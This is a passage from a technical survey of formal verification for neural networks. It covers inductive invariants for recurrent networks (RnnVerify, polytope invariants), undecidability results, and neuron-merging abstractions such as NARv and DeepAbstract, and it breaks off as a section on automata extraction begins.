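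| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

The gains over PROVER are large on the small networks, but the explanation for them is not convincing. Lin and colleagues say that earlier methods lose precision by choosing the upper and lower planes independently. However, no term or constraint in their formula involves both planes, so optimising them together gives the same result as optimising them separately. The formula does add a preference for flat planes, which is strong with the published weights. In the example with $o$ in $[0,1]$ and $c$ in $[-1,1]$, it would select planes with an average gap of more than 0.7, compared with 0.19 for the best ones. Perhaps the implementation scales the two quantities differently.

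DeepPrism has a small advantage over PROVER on speech. It certified 46% to PROVER's 44% for the 35 spoken words at −100 dB, and 88% to 86% for spoken digits at −90 dB. The gap was wider on film reviews with perturbations of 0.05, where DeepPrism certified 84% and PROVER 77%.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage also becomes small when both tools mix several planes. How the rectangle is divided then matters more. In a network with 4 steps and two layers of 32 units, at a perturbation of 0.020, PROVER's division into four triangles certified 20% of the images. Four smaller rectangles certified 54% in about the same time (22 seconds), and sixteen rectangles certified 64% in 38 seconds.

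### Splitting the inputs of a product

Even with the best planes, some gap remains as long as each product is bounded over its full rectangle. Branch and bound can reduce this gap further. Lin and Hong split hidden neurons at selected time steps. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, which is part of α,β-CROWN and can split any value that feeds into a nonlinear operation.

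If we split the example at $c=0$, the average gap between the best planes falls from about 0.19 to about 0.10 in each half. For an unstable ReLU it would fall to zero.

A verifier has more choices of what to split in an LSTM than in a ReLU network. It can split either factor of a product, and one value may feed several operations. For example, the cell state $c_t$ enters both $\tanh(c_t)$ and the product with the next forget gate, so splitting its range tightens the bounds on both. GenBaB therefore chooses which value to split rather than which operation.

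Like the method of Lin and Hong for smooth activations, GenBaB splits a range at the point that minimises the total gap between the upper and lower bounds. Before verification starts, it finds these points for a grid of possible ranges for each kind of operation and stores them in a table. If a value feeds several operations, it adds up their gaps. During verification it looks up the nearest stored range, so it optimises the split points once per network rather than once per input.

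GenBaB decides which value to split by estimating how much each candidate would improve the final bound. Recomputing all the bounds for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB reuses linear bounds from the previous pass. The benefit depends on how strongly curved the operations are. On a feed-forward network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations, GenBaB raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%. The same method applies to the products inside attention layers.

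## Invariants: proofs that avoid unrolling

The methods in the last two sections prove a property for one sequence length at a time, and longer sequences cost more or give looser bounds. An inductive invariant can take the length out of the proof. Suppose a network updates its hidden state by $h_t=g(h_{t-1},x_t)$. A condition $I$ on the hidden state proves a property for sequences of every length if it passes three checks:

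- The initial state satisfies $I$.
- If $h$ satisfies $I$ and $x$ is an allowed input, then $g(h,x)$ satisfies $I$ as well.
- No state that satisfies $I$ produces a bad output.

If the first two checks pass, then by induction every state the network can reach satisfies $I$. Each of the three checks needs at most one copy of the network.

In the example of Hosseini and colleagues, the output is always 0 but the computed bounds keep rising. Here $z=0$ is an invariant, and checking it requires splitting one neuron once, whatever the sequence length.

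Checking an invariant is therefore ordinary feed-forward verification. The hard part is finding one.

### The snapshot network

Jacoby and colleagues automated both parts in the tool RnnVerify, which sends its queries to the feed-forward verifier Marabou. Their invariants may depend on time, so a bound on the hidden state can grow from step to step. They describe the hidden state through memory units. At step $t$, a memory unit $m$ holds its neuron's previous value, $h_{t-1}$, which is 0 at step 1.

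The tool turns a query about the recurrent network into a query about a feed-forward "snapshot network":

1. It takes one copy of the network and replaces every memory unit by an input neuron with the same outgoing weights.
2. It adds an input $t$ for the time, a real number between 1 and $T_{\max}$. This input feeds into no other neuron and appears only in the constraints.
3. It adds the invariant to the input condition, which limits each memory input in terms of $t$.
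4. It keeps the original conditions on inputs and outputs, now applied to a single step.

The snapshot network has one neuron more than the original, whatever the value of $T_{\max}$.

For example, the one-neuron network $h_t=\max(0,h_{t-1}+x_t)$ has inputs in $[-3,3]$, and the bad condition is an output of 16 or more within five steps. The invariant is $m\le3(t-1)$, where $m$ stands for $h_{t-1}$. The snapshot query is $x\in[-3,3]$, $1\le t\le5$, $m\le3(t-1)$ and $\max(0,m+x)\ge16$. No values satisfy it, because $m+x$ is at most $3\cdot4+3=15$.

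A second query proves the invariant itself. At $t=1$ the memory is 0, as the invariant requires. For the induction step, the tool uses the fact that the neuron's present value is the next step's memory. It asks whether $m\le3(t-1)$ and $x\in[-3,3]$ can hold together with $\max(0,m+x)>3t$. They cannot, since $m+x\le3t$. (This query also needs the constraint $t\ge1$, which the paper's printed version omits. Without it, $t=-1$, $m=-6$ and $x=0$ would be a spurious counterexample, because the neuron's value of 0 is above $3t=-3$.)

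If the snapshot query has no solution, neither does the original one. A solution is inconclusive, because it may use a memory value that the network cannot have at that time. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem for relaxed sets of hidden states in general, which can include combinations that no real history produces.

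The basic construction assumes the same conditions at every step. An appendix extends the construction to conditions that are linear in time, such as $4t\le x_t\le5t$, and to bad outputs at one particular step.

### Searching for the coefficients

RnnVerify looks only for invariants of the form $\alpha_l(t-1)\le m\le\alpha_u(t-1)$. Jacoby and colleagues chose this template because most feed-forward verifiers accept linear constraints.

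With a single memory unit, binary search finds the upper coefficient $\alpha_u$. The value is too small if the induction step fails, and too large if the induction step succeeds but the snapshot query still has a solution. In the example, the induction step requires $\alpha_u\ge3$. The snapshot network's output is at most $4\alpha_u+3$, which stays below 16 only if $\alpha_u<3.25$. A search over $[-16,16]$ tries 0, 8, 4, 2 and then 3, which gives a proof.

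Memory units in the same layer interact, and this makes the search much harder. Consider two neurons

$$v_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1+m_2-x),\qquad v_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-m_1+m_2+x),$$

with inputs in $[-3,3]$ and three time steps. Suppose the first guess is $m_1\le8(t-1)$ and $m_2\le0$. The bound on $m_1$ passes the induction step, because $8(t-1)+3\le8t$. The bound on $m_2$ does not. If $x=3$ at every step, $m_1$ stays at 0 and $m_2$ grows by 3 each time, so its coefficient must be at least 3. But with $m_2\le3(t-1)$, the bound on $m_1$ no longer passes. At $t=3$ the assumptions allow $v_1$ to reach $16+6+3=25$, and the invariant permits only 24. (Jacoby and colleagues use 2 as the new coefficient for $m_2$. That is too small for $m_2$ itself, and the bound on $m_1$ would in fact survive it, with 23 against 24.)

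Raising the first coefficient to 9 repairs the invariant for three steps. For $T$ steps the coefficient has to be $3T$, so the bound on $m_1$ grows quadratically with the sequence length, although the real value grows only linearly. The bound is loose because bounding the two memories separately allows both to be at their maximum at once. In the real network, $m_2$ drops to 0 as soon as $m_1$ exceeds it by more than 3.

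RnnVerify therefore searches for all of a layer's coefficients together, using a mixed-integer linear program. The program contains the induction constraints for each step from 1 to $T_{\max}$ and minimises the total width of the bounds. It must list each step separately because $\alpha_u(t-1)$ is linear in the unknown $\alpha_u$ only when $t$ is a fixed number. If the resulting invariant is too weak to prove the property, the tool requires slightly tighter coefficients and solves the program again. The program grows with the sequence length, but it covers one layer instead of the whole network, and it was never the bottleneck in the experiments.

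When the memory units are in different layers, the tool can bound one layer at a time and use each result for the next. Even then, a true bound may be useless because it is not inductive. An appendix adds a second layer that sums the outputs of the one-neuron network. Those outputs are at most $3t$, so the second memory contains at most $3+6+9+12=30$ at step 5. The appendix uses the bound $9(t-1)$, which is 36 at step 5, to show that the output stays below 60 for five steps.

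The bound is correct, but it fails the induction step. At $t=4$ it allows a memory of 27, and the first layer can add 12, for a total of 39. The bound allows only 36 at the next step. The smallest coefficient that works is 12, but it gives an output bound of $48+15=63$ at step 5, which is too high for the proof. The quadratic bound $\tfrac32t(t-1)$ is inductive and gives an output bound of 45, but it doesn't fit the template.

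### What linear invariants proved

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each. The networks distinguish 20 speakers and have one or two recurrent layers with 2 to 8 memory units per layer, followed by five ordinary layers of 32 neurons. For each network, they took 25 random input vectors, repeated each vector for 2 to 20 steps, and allowed every number in it to change by up to 0.01 at every step. They then tried to prove that the second-ranked speaker could not overtake the first at the last step. Such a proof does not rule out a third speaker winning, and repeating one vector is not much like speech.

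RnnVerify finished all 2,850 queries, with a median time of 5.39 seconds, an average of 48.67 seconds and a maximum of 5,701 seconds. It proved 1,919 of them (67%). The other 931 are inconclusive. Those networks may be vulnerable, or the proof may need a better invariant.

The table shows how many of the 25 queries the tool proved for selected sequence lengths.

| Memory units | 2 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
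|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2, then 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4, then 2 | 25 | 23 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| 4, then 4 | 25 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The 67% figure depends heavily on the choice of networks. The two smallest networks account for 950 of the proofs. With eight units in one layer, the tool proved 64 of 475 queries, and 25 of those covered only two time steps. Recurrent layers used in practice are far wider.

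RnnVerify is clearly faster than unrolling. On a separate, smaller network, it settled a query covering 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, which uses unrolling, had not finished after 24 hours.

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline over longer sequences to their template, since the bounds keep rising with $t$ while the neurons' values usually do not. A network with one neuron shows the mismatch:

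$$h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5h_{t-1}+x_t),\qquad x_t\in[-1,1],\qquad h_0=0.$$

The interval $[0,2]$ is an invariant, because $0.5\cdot2+1=2$. The template $m\le\alpha_u(t-1)$ cannot express any constant bound except zero. The first step can bring the state to 1, so $\alpha_u$ must be at least 1, and at step 20 the template allows the memory to be 19, although the real value is always below 2. In this case the template $m\le\alpha t+\beta$ would be enough, but it adds a second coefficient to search for.

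Some networks have a constant invariant that can be found without a search. Suppose one step multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $L<1$, and one step from the zero state ends within distance $D$ of zero. Then the ball of radius $D/(1-L)$ around zero is an invariant, since $LD/(1-L)+D=D/(1-L)$. In the example, $L=0.5$ and $D=1$, so the radius is 2. The ball may be too large to prove the property, and ordinary training does not ensure $L<1$. The sampling procedure in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* likewise works only for networks that are input-to-state stable.

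### Polytope invariants

A polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, can express relations between neurons, such as that two memories are never large at once. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, used polytopes as invariants for a network from neuroscience. Researchers had trained the network on a task also given to people and animals, in which the subject watches randomly moving dots and reports whether they drift left or right on average.

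The network has seven hidden neurons and runs for 110 steps. For the first 10 steps the inputs are constant, so a single calculation gives the state. The network then reads a noisy signal for 50 steps and has another 50 to respond. It makes a choice if its last ten outputs are all at least 0.5 or all at most $-0.5$. The main property requires the network to choose correctly whenever every sample of the signal lies in a given range on one side of zero. The allowed inputs stay the same within each phase, which makes an invariant possible.

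The method starts from a polytope $P$ that contains some of the reachable states and enlarges it:

1. Compute the image $Q$ of $P$ under one step with all allowed inputs. It is a union of polytopes, with one piece for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs.
2. If $Q$ lies inside $P$, stop, because $P$ is an invariant.
3. Otherwise move each face of $P$ outwards until $P$ includes every corner of $Q$, cut the result down to the smallest box around both, and repeat.

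If $P$ grows too large to be safe, the method discards it, computes the exact image one step further, and restarts from there. If the method succeeds in the signal phase, the proof also covers longer signals, because the state never leaves $P$.

The procedure may not terminate. For the network $h_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5h_{t-1}+x_t)$, starting from $h_0=0$, it produces the intervals $[0,1]$, $[0,1.5]$, $[0,1.75]$ and so on. They approach $[0,2]$, but none of them contains its own image. The larger interval $[0,3]$ does, since its image is $[0,2.5]$. Widening, the standard remedy in program analysis, guarantees termination by deliberately enlarging the interval more than the procedure would. Zhang and colleagues thought it might enlarge the interval too much.

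The experiments covered 30 signal ranges, with a time limit of 100 minutes each, and compared invariants with two other polytope methods and with NNV's star sets. One polytope method propagates the pieces exactly, and the other merges pieces and undoes the merging where a proof fails. The "easy" ranges are those for which interval arithmetic suffices.

| Signal ranges | Exact polytopes | Merging and refinement | Invariants | NNV, exact | NNV, approximate |
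|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 easy | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| 8 hard, positive | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 hard, negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In the hard positive ranges, the number of polytopes grows rapidly, and an invariant avoids propagating them further. In the hard negative ranges, the polytopes themselves become too complicated, with about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. Star sets do not store faces, and NNV needed half a second for these cases. But checking an invariant requires a containment test, and NNV has to convert its star sets back into polytopes to perform it.

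A second property concerns a single sample that contradicts all the others. Here exact star sets solved 29 of 48 cases and invariants 23.

These results come from one tiny network that the team trained to be easy to verify. The team used floating-point solvers for the proofs and assumed, without proving it, that rounding errors were insignificant. A model checker with exact arithmetic solved variants of the first property but took more than 20 hours.

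Later work on networks with memory, including Zhang and Xu's, still carries sets from step to step. This covers sequences of every length only if the set for some step lies inside a set from an earlier step, because the union of the sets computed so far is then an invariant. Implicit networks raise similar questions about fixed points. For agents that act on an environment, verifiers combine invariants with a search for runs that eventually repeat.

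### What a verifier can decide

For a ReLU network and a fixed number of steps, every query with linear conditions is decidable, because unrolling turns it into a feed-forward query. Without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can settle every query. Bollig proves this by reduction from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Each letter of a finite alphabet stands for a pair of binary strings, and the problem is to decide whether, for some sequence of letters, joining the first strings gives the same result as joining the second strings. If $a$ stands for (1, 11) and $b$ for (11, 1), then $ab$ is a solution, because both sides give 111.

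A recurrent network can do this joining. It stores a binary string as a fraction $p$ between 0 and 1, with the newest digit first after the point, and appends a digit $u$ by replacing $p$ with $(p+u)/2$. Starting from 0, appending 1, 1 and 0 in turn gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375, the last of which is 0.011 in binary. Appending a whole string takes several such steps, which combine into one affine map, so each letter corresponds to one affine map.

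The network's weights are fixed, but the map must depend on the letter the network reads, so a ReLU selects the map. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+s-1)$ equals $a$ when $s=1$ and 0 when $s=0$. The network applies the maps for all letters, sets $s=1$ only for the current letter, and adds the results at the next step.

It does this with two fractions, $p_1$ for the first strings and $p_2$ for the second. The construction makes every string begin with 1, so equal fractions mean equal strings. Some input sequence therefore makes $p_1=p_2$ exactly when the correspondence problem has a solution. Bollig presents the fractions as probabilities in a probabilistic automaton, and his version needs only one inequality on the output.

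The proof assumes that sequences can have any length, that the inputs come from a finite set of exact letters, and that the network calculates with unlimited precision. Unlimited precision is essential because the fractions gain digits at every step.

The second is less important than it looks. Practical queries usually allow a full box of values, and a solver could pick values in the box that encode nothing. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) solves this problem for recurrent networks whose only input is their starting state. Each step applies a feed-forward ReLU network whose layers are only four neurons wide. The recurrent network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and stores the machine's tape in numbers written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. Numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/3 and 1/2, and those that start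 with 3 lie between 5/6 and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a continuous function read the first digit.

Almost all points in the box contain invalid digits, so one coordinate of the state becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads one, and never returns to zero. The query can require this coordinate to be zero at the end.

The difficulty of these queries depends on how the number of steps is limited. If the limit is written in unary, with one symbol per step, the problem is NP-complete. If it is written in binary, where 20 digits can express a million steps, the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. With no limit, the problem is undecidable. Restricting a verifier to very narrow networks therefore does not make the problem easy.

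For smooth activations such as the hyperbolic tangent, it is an open question whether exact queries are decidable. Bournez and colleagues consider a tolerant version, in which a verifier may give either answer if the output gets close to the bad region without reaching it. This version is also NP-complete when layers are six neurons wide and the limit on steps is written in unary. The recurrent case without a limit is unlikely to be easier, since *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) cites results that recurrent networks with sigmoidal activations can simulate any Turing machine.

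Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, so a deployed network has finitely many hidden states. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) cites a proof that finite-precision ReLU networks are equivalent to finite automata, for which such questions are decidable. Bollig gives a related exercise in which the hidden neurons can output only 0 or 1, which makes the problem decidable. This helps little in practice, because even eight neurons with 32 bits each have $2^{256}$ possible states, far too many to list.

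With exact arithmetic, undecidability also implies that some ReLU networks that read letters satisfy a property that no invariant made of finitely many polytopes with rational coefficients can prove. If every true property had such an invariant, a program could decide every query by alternately testing input sequences and candidate invariants until it found a violation or a proof. No such program exists, because the problem is undecidable. The same argument applies to any other template whose candidates a program can list and check.

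## Merging neurons to get a smaller network

An inductive invariant makes a proof independent of the sequence length, but wide layers are still hard to verify. RnnVerify proved few properties once a layer had eight memory units. Structural abstraction merges neurons to make layers narrower, and Elboher and colleagues' method merges them so that the smaller network's output is never lower than the original's.

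### Sorting neurons by their effect on the output

When two neurons both raise the output as their values increase, one merged neuron can safely replace them if its value is at least as large as either of theirs. When both lower the output as their values increase, the merged value must be at most as large as either. The method therefore labels each hidden neuron "inc" if increasing its value raises the output, and "dec" if decreasing its value does.

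Most neurons are neither inc nor dec at first, because they raise the output along some paths and lower it along others. The method replaces each such neuron with copies that have the same incoming weights, and divides the outgoing weights among them. It works backwards from the output, which counts as inc. A positive weight into an inc neuron, or a negative weight into a dec neuron, goes to an inc copy. All other weights go to a dec copy. The copies compute the same value and each outgoing weight appears once, so the network's output does not change.

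For example, a neuron might have outgoing weights of 2 and −1 to two inc neurons and 4 to a dec neuron. Its inc copy keeps the 2, and its dec copy keeps the −1 and the 4. Elboher and colleagues also require each copy's outgoing weights to have the same sign, which takes three copies here and up to four in general. Liu and colleagues drop this requirement, so their preparation at most doubles the size of the network.

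### A merge in numbers

An example from Liu and colleagues has two hidden neurons. Let both inputs lie between 0 and 1:

$$v_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+1),\qquad v_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1-3x_2+2),\qquad y=2v_1+v_2.$$

Both neurons are inc, because their outgoing weights are positive. The merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the larger bias, and its outgoing weight is the sum of the two old ones:

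$$\bar v=\mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1-x_2+2),\qquad \bar y=3\bar v.$$

On the input $(1,1)$, the original network outputs 5 and the merged network outputs 15. For dec neurons, the rule uses the smaller weights and biases instead.

Taking the larger weight is only safe if it multiplies a number that is never negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, but the network's own inputs may be. At $x_1=0$, $x_2=-2$, the original network outputs 14 and the merged one only 12. Liu and colleagues state their result for every input, without this condition. Subtracting each input's lower limit and correcting the biases solves the problem.

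Now let the bad condition be $y>12$. The original network's output is at most 10, which it reaches at $(1,0)$, but the merged network outputs 18 there. This input is a spurious counterexample, so the method splits the merged neuron. Refinement must end because finitely many splits restore the original neurons. A later technique called residual reasoning, which is unrelated to residual networks, reuses proof work from earlier rounds.

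When a merged neuron replaces many originals, the method has to choose which one to split off. Elboher and colleagues describe three neurons with incoming weights $(1,-2)$, $(4,-1)$ and $(2,-3)$, which merge into one with weights $(4,-1)$. At the spurious counterexample $(1,0)$, the originals have values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron has value 4. The method scores each original by multiplying its change in value by its largest change in weight. The scores are 9, 0 and 4, so the method splits off the first neuron.

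Liu and colleagues add a second operation, freezing a neuron at a constant. They freeze an inc neuron at its upper bound and a dec neuron at its lower bound. In the example, $v_1$ is at most 2, so freezing it gives $\bar y=4+v_2$. Since $\bar y$ is at most 10, this proves the property with one hidden neuron left. Their tool, NARv, estimates at each step whether merging or freezing loses less accuracy.

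The order of merges in neighbouring layers can change the resulting weight. Suppose neuron $a$ has weights 1 and 3 to neurons $c$ and $d$ in the next layer, and neuron $b$ has weights 4 and 2. Merging $a$ with $b$ first adds their weights, giving 5 to each of $c$ and $d$, and merging $c$ with $d$ then keeps the larger weight, which is still 5. In the opposite order, merging $c$ with $d$ keeps 3 from $a$ and 4 from $b$, and merging $a$ with $b$ adds these to give 7. Both results are safe, but undoing merges in an arbitrary order may not be, so NARv records which merges depend on which others.

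### What merging achieved on feed-forward networks

Elboher and colleagues tested their method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks for airborne collision avoidance, each with 300 hidden neurons. With a limit of 20 hours per query, the verifier Marabou solved 35 of 90 queries without merging and 58 with it. On the queries that both versions solved, merging cut the median time from 63,671 to 1,045 seconds.

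The networks on which merging succeeded, however, averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals (including inputs and outputs), because the copying step had first quadrupled the hidden layers. On 900 robustness queries, the average size fell to 104 neurons and the median time fell from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds, but the version with merging solved only 805 of the queries, while Marabou alone solved 893.

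Liu and colleagues ran both merging methods on ACAS Xu robustness queries, 900 for each radius, with a one-hour limit. In the table, "merging only" is Elboher and colleagues' method, set to merge as far as possible before the first attempt. The sizes are averages over the solved queries.

| Radius | Solved, merging only | Solved, NARv | Hidden neurons, merging only | Hidden neurons, NARv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
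| 0.01 | 884 | 888 | 828 | 271 |
| 0.02 | 731 | 881 | 824 | 210 |
| 0.03 | 368 | 893 | 784 | 212 |
| 0.04 | 233 | 886 | 684 | 229 |

NARv's networks are 10% to 30% smaller than the originals. Merging alone left far more than the 104 neurons that Elboher and colleagues reported, but the two evaluations used different radii and time limits.

Merging helps most on hard queries. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, Marabou alone solved 7 of 25 queries at radius 0.05 with a ten-hour limit per query, and NARv with Marabou solved 20. At radius 0.02 both solved all 25, but the combination took 100 seconds on average and Marabou alone took 60.

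### Merging neurons that behave alike

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) compares neurons by their values on a set of sample inputs. A clustering algorithm groups neurons with similar values, and one neuron from each group replaces the others and takes over their outgoing weights. This removed 5.7% of the neurons from a network with six layers of 50 neurons and 61.7% from one with six layers of 1,000, while lowering accuracy by at most one percentage point.

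The smaller network's output can be above or below the original's, so a proof about the smaller network does not directly apply to the original. To transfer the proof, Ashok and colleagues widen the bounds in every layer by the distance between each neuron and its group's representative. They tested this on a network with six layers of 300 neurons. On the full network, the verifier DeepPoly proved robustness on 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, they could still prove the original network robust on 195 images, in 36 minutes. This fell to 63 images with 18.1% removed and to none with 19.4% removed, although DeepPoly still verified the smaller network itself on 196 images.

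Even this correction, as stated, can miss real behaviour, because the paper measures the distances only on the sample inputs. For example, the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ both equal 1 at the sample $(1,1)$, so their distance is zero, but they differ at almost every point nearby.

*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) instead bounds the neurons' values over the whole input set of one query. If the ranges of several neurons fall within the same narrow band, the method removes them and adds the range of their combined contribution to the next layer's bias. In the example above, if both inputs are within 0.01 of 1, then $v_1$ lies between 0.98 and 1.02. Removing it adds the interval $[1.96,2.04]$ to the output's bias.

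The reduced network bounds the original output from above and below, so the method doesn't need inc and dec labels, and it also works for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. However, the reduction is valid only for inputs in that set, and it discards information about how the removed neurons depend on the input. The method starts with a very small network and keeps more neurons if the proof fails.

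On MNIST networks with two to six layers of 256 neurons, merging left 5% to 15% of the neurons on average, and the proofs still succeeded for all tested images. On an ACAS Xu property, it left 61%, and verification time fell from 7.4 to 4.2 seconds. A small network can still be useless if its output sets are too large. Ladner and Althoff point out that an earlier method, INNAbstract, shrinks ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons but produces output sets with a radius of up to $10^{17}$.

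*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) uses bound propagation to find stable ReLU neurons and removes them without changing the network's behaviour.

### Merging in convolutional networks

Merging with maxima destroys the structure of a convolutional layer. Consider a one-dimensional filter with weights 2 and −1, and two neighbouring inc neurons:

$$v_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2),\qquad v_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_2-x_3).$$

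Writing the missing weights as zeros and taking maxima gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+2x_2)$. This neuron no longer uses the shared filter, so the verifier must store its weights separately. The merge is also imprecise, because for inputs between 0 and 1 the merged neuron can reach 4, while each original neuron is at most 2. If the two windows do not overlap, the merge replaces every negative weight with zero.

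Merging two whole channels, position by position, would avoid this problem, because taking the larger of each pair of corresponding weights in two filters gives another filter. But it could not exploit the similarity between neighbouring pixels.

Ladner and Althoff write each convolution as a sparse matrix and merge neurons with similar values, wherever those neurons are in the image. They replace neurons by ranges and never take maxima of weights, so negative weights do not disappear. In a CIFAR-10 picture of a truck, with a radius of 0.01, all 3,072 pixel values fall into 21 groups. On three networks with two convolutional layers each, merging left about 10% of the neurons. For another network, merging pixels before the first layer cut the average verification time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

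Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, remove connections instead of merging neurons. Their tool computes bounds for neurons in one layer, cuts their incoming connections, and treats these neurons as new inputs that can take any value within their bounds. It then deletes all earlier neurons that no longer influence the output. In a convolutional network, cutting off a few neurons can let the tool delete many earlier ones, because each neuron takes input from only a small window of the previous layer. In a fully connected network, the remaining neurons would still depend on almost all earlier neurons.

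If the abstract network gives a spurious counterexample, the tool restores some of the connections. The abstract network is fully connected, so this method does not preserve weight sharing either, but it avoids converting the deleted part. On three MNIST networks with about 2,700 to 4,600 neurons, the tool solved 13% more queries than Marabou alone and cut the average time by 15.7% on the queries that both solved. The gains came from queries where the tool proved the property. Ostrovsky and colleagues report that when a real counterexample existed, the tool often had to restore the entire network before finding one.

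### Merging in recurrent networks

For a fixed number of steps, a verifier can unroll a recurrent network and merge neurons in the result. But each time step then has its own labels and merges, so a proof does not extend to longer sequences. Merging neurons in the recurrent network itself would be more useful, but Liu and colleagues called this an open problem in 2022.

The difficulty is that a hidden neuron feeds into the hidden neurons of the next step, including possibly itself. Its label must therefore agree with the labels at the other end of its feedback connections. A positive recurrent weight requires the same label at both ends, and a negative one requires opposite labels. The following example and analysis are original and do not come from the literature. Take two hidden neurons that start at 0 and an input between 0 and 1:

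$$p_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_t-q_{t-1}),\qquad q_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-p_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=p_t+q_t.$$

The output weights are positive, so both neurons should be inc. But the feedback weights are −1, so the neurons should have opposite labels. No assignment satisfies both conditions. If we ignore the feedback and merge them as inc neurons, we get $u_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_t-u_{t-1})$ with output $2u_t$. With $x_t=1$ at every step, this network outputs 0 at step 2, while the original outputs 1. The merge is unsound because a value that is too high at one step makes the next one too low.

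Copying solves this as it does in a feed-forward network. Give each neuron an inc copy and a dec copy, and connect them so that all labels agree:

$$p^+_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_t-q^-_{t-1}),\qquad q^+_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-p^-_{t-1}),$$

$$p^-_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_t-q^+_{t-1}),\qquad q^-_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-p^+_{t-1}).$$

The output is $p^+_t+q^+_t$. Both copies of a neuron always have the same value, so nothing has changed yet. Merging the two inc copies into $u$ and the two dec copies into $d$ gives

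$$u_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_t-d_{t-1}),\qquad d_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t-u_{t-1}),\qquad \bar y_t=2u_t.$$

The table shows the outputs for $x_t=1$.

| Step | Original | Merged, ignoring feedback | Merged, with consistent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

This small network still has two neurons after merging, but a wide layer could also shrink to two. The construction is sound for sequences of any length if the network is a vanilla ReLU network with a zero initial state and nonnegative inputs. At the start, the value of every merged inc neuron is at least as large as the values of the neurons it represents, and the value of every merged dec neuron is at most as large. The chosen weights preserve both conditions at each step.

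An LSTM is harder to handle because it multiplies gates by the cell state, and the sign of that state determines whether opening a gate raises or lowers the product. The gate's label therefore depends on the current state, and copying neurons does not change that.

Even for a vanilla network, a sound merge may be too imprecise to prove anything. The error recursion for unrolled networks applies here too, with $d$ now the error that merging adds in one step. If $d=0.01$ and one step multiplies existing errors by at most $L=0.9$, the total error after 50 steps is at most about 0.10. With $L=1.1$, the bound is about 11.6.

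Merging can also make a stable network unstable. Consider

$$p_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t+1.5\,q_{t-1}),\qquad q_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t+0.3\,p_{t-1}),\qquad y_t=p_t+q_t,$$

again with inputs between 0 and 1. A change that travels once around the loop shrinks to $1.5\cdot0.3=0.45$ of its size, and the output never exceeds 7. All weights are positive, so both neurons are inc and need no copies. The merged neuron is $u_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t+1.5\,u_{t-1})$, and its output $2u_t$ can reach about 227 after ten steps. A useful method would therefore have to check how a merge changes the feedback, as well as how similar the two neurons' weights are.

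The other reduction methods depend on bounds for the hidden state. Cutting the connections into the hidden state with the method of Ostrovsky and colleagues gives essentially the snapshot network of RnnVerify, which replaces the memory units with bounded inputs. The invariant that supplies those bounds therefore limits how useful the cut is.

Ladner and Althoff's reduction is valid at later steps only while the state stays in the set for which they computed it. They tested reusing a reduction on a simulated quadrotor with a feed-forward controller. After four seconds, when the quadrotor had almost settled at its target altitude, they enlarged the set of possible states by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the controller for that set. The smaller controller was valid for 60% of the remaining evaluations, and the verifier used the original for the rest. For a recurrent network, an invariant could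 provide a set that the hidden state never leaves, so one reduction would be valid at every step.

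## Automata learned from recurrent networks

Merging neurons makes a recurrent network smaller, but its hidden state is still continuous. If the network reads letters from a finite alphabet and answers yes or no, a deterministic finite automaton, which is a much simpler model, can stand in for it. An automaton has finitely many states, including one start state and some accepting states. Each letter moves it from its current state to a fixed next state, and it accepts a word if it ends in an accepting state. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) lists malware detection and DNA-protein binding among the applications where recurrent networks read such alphabets.

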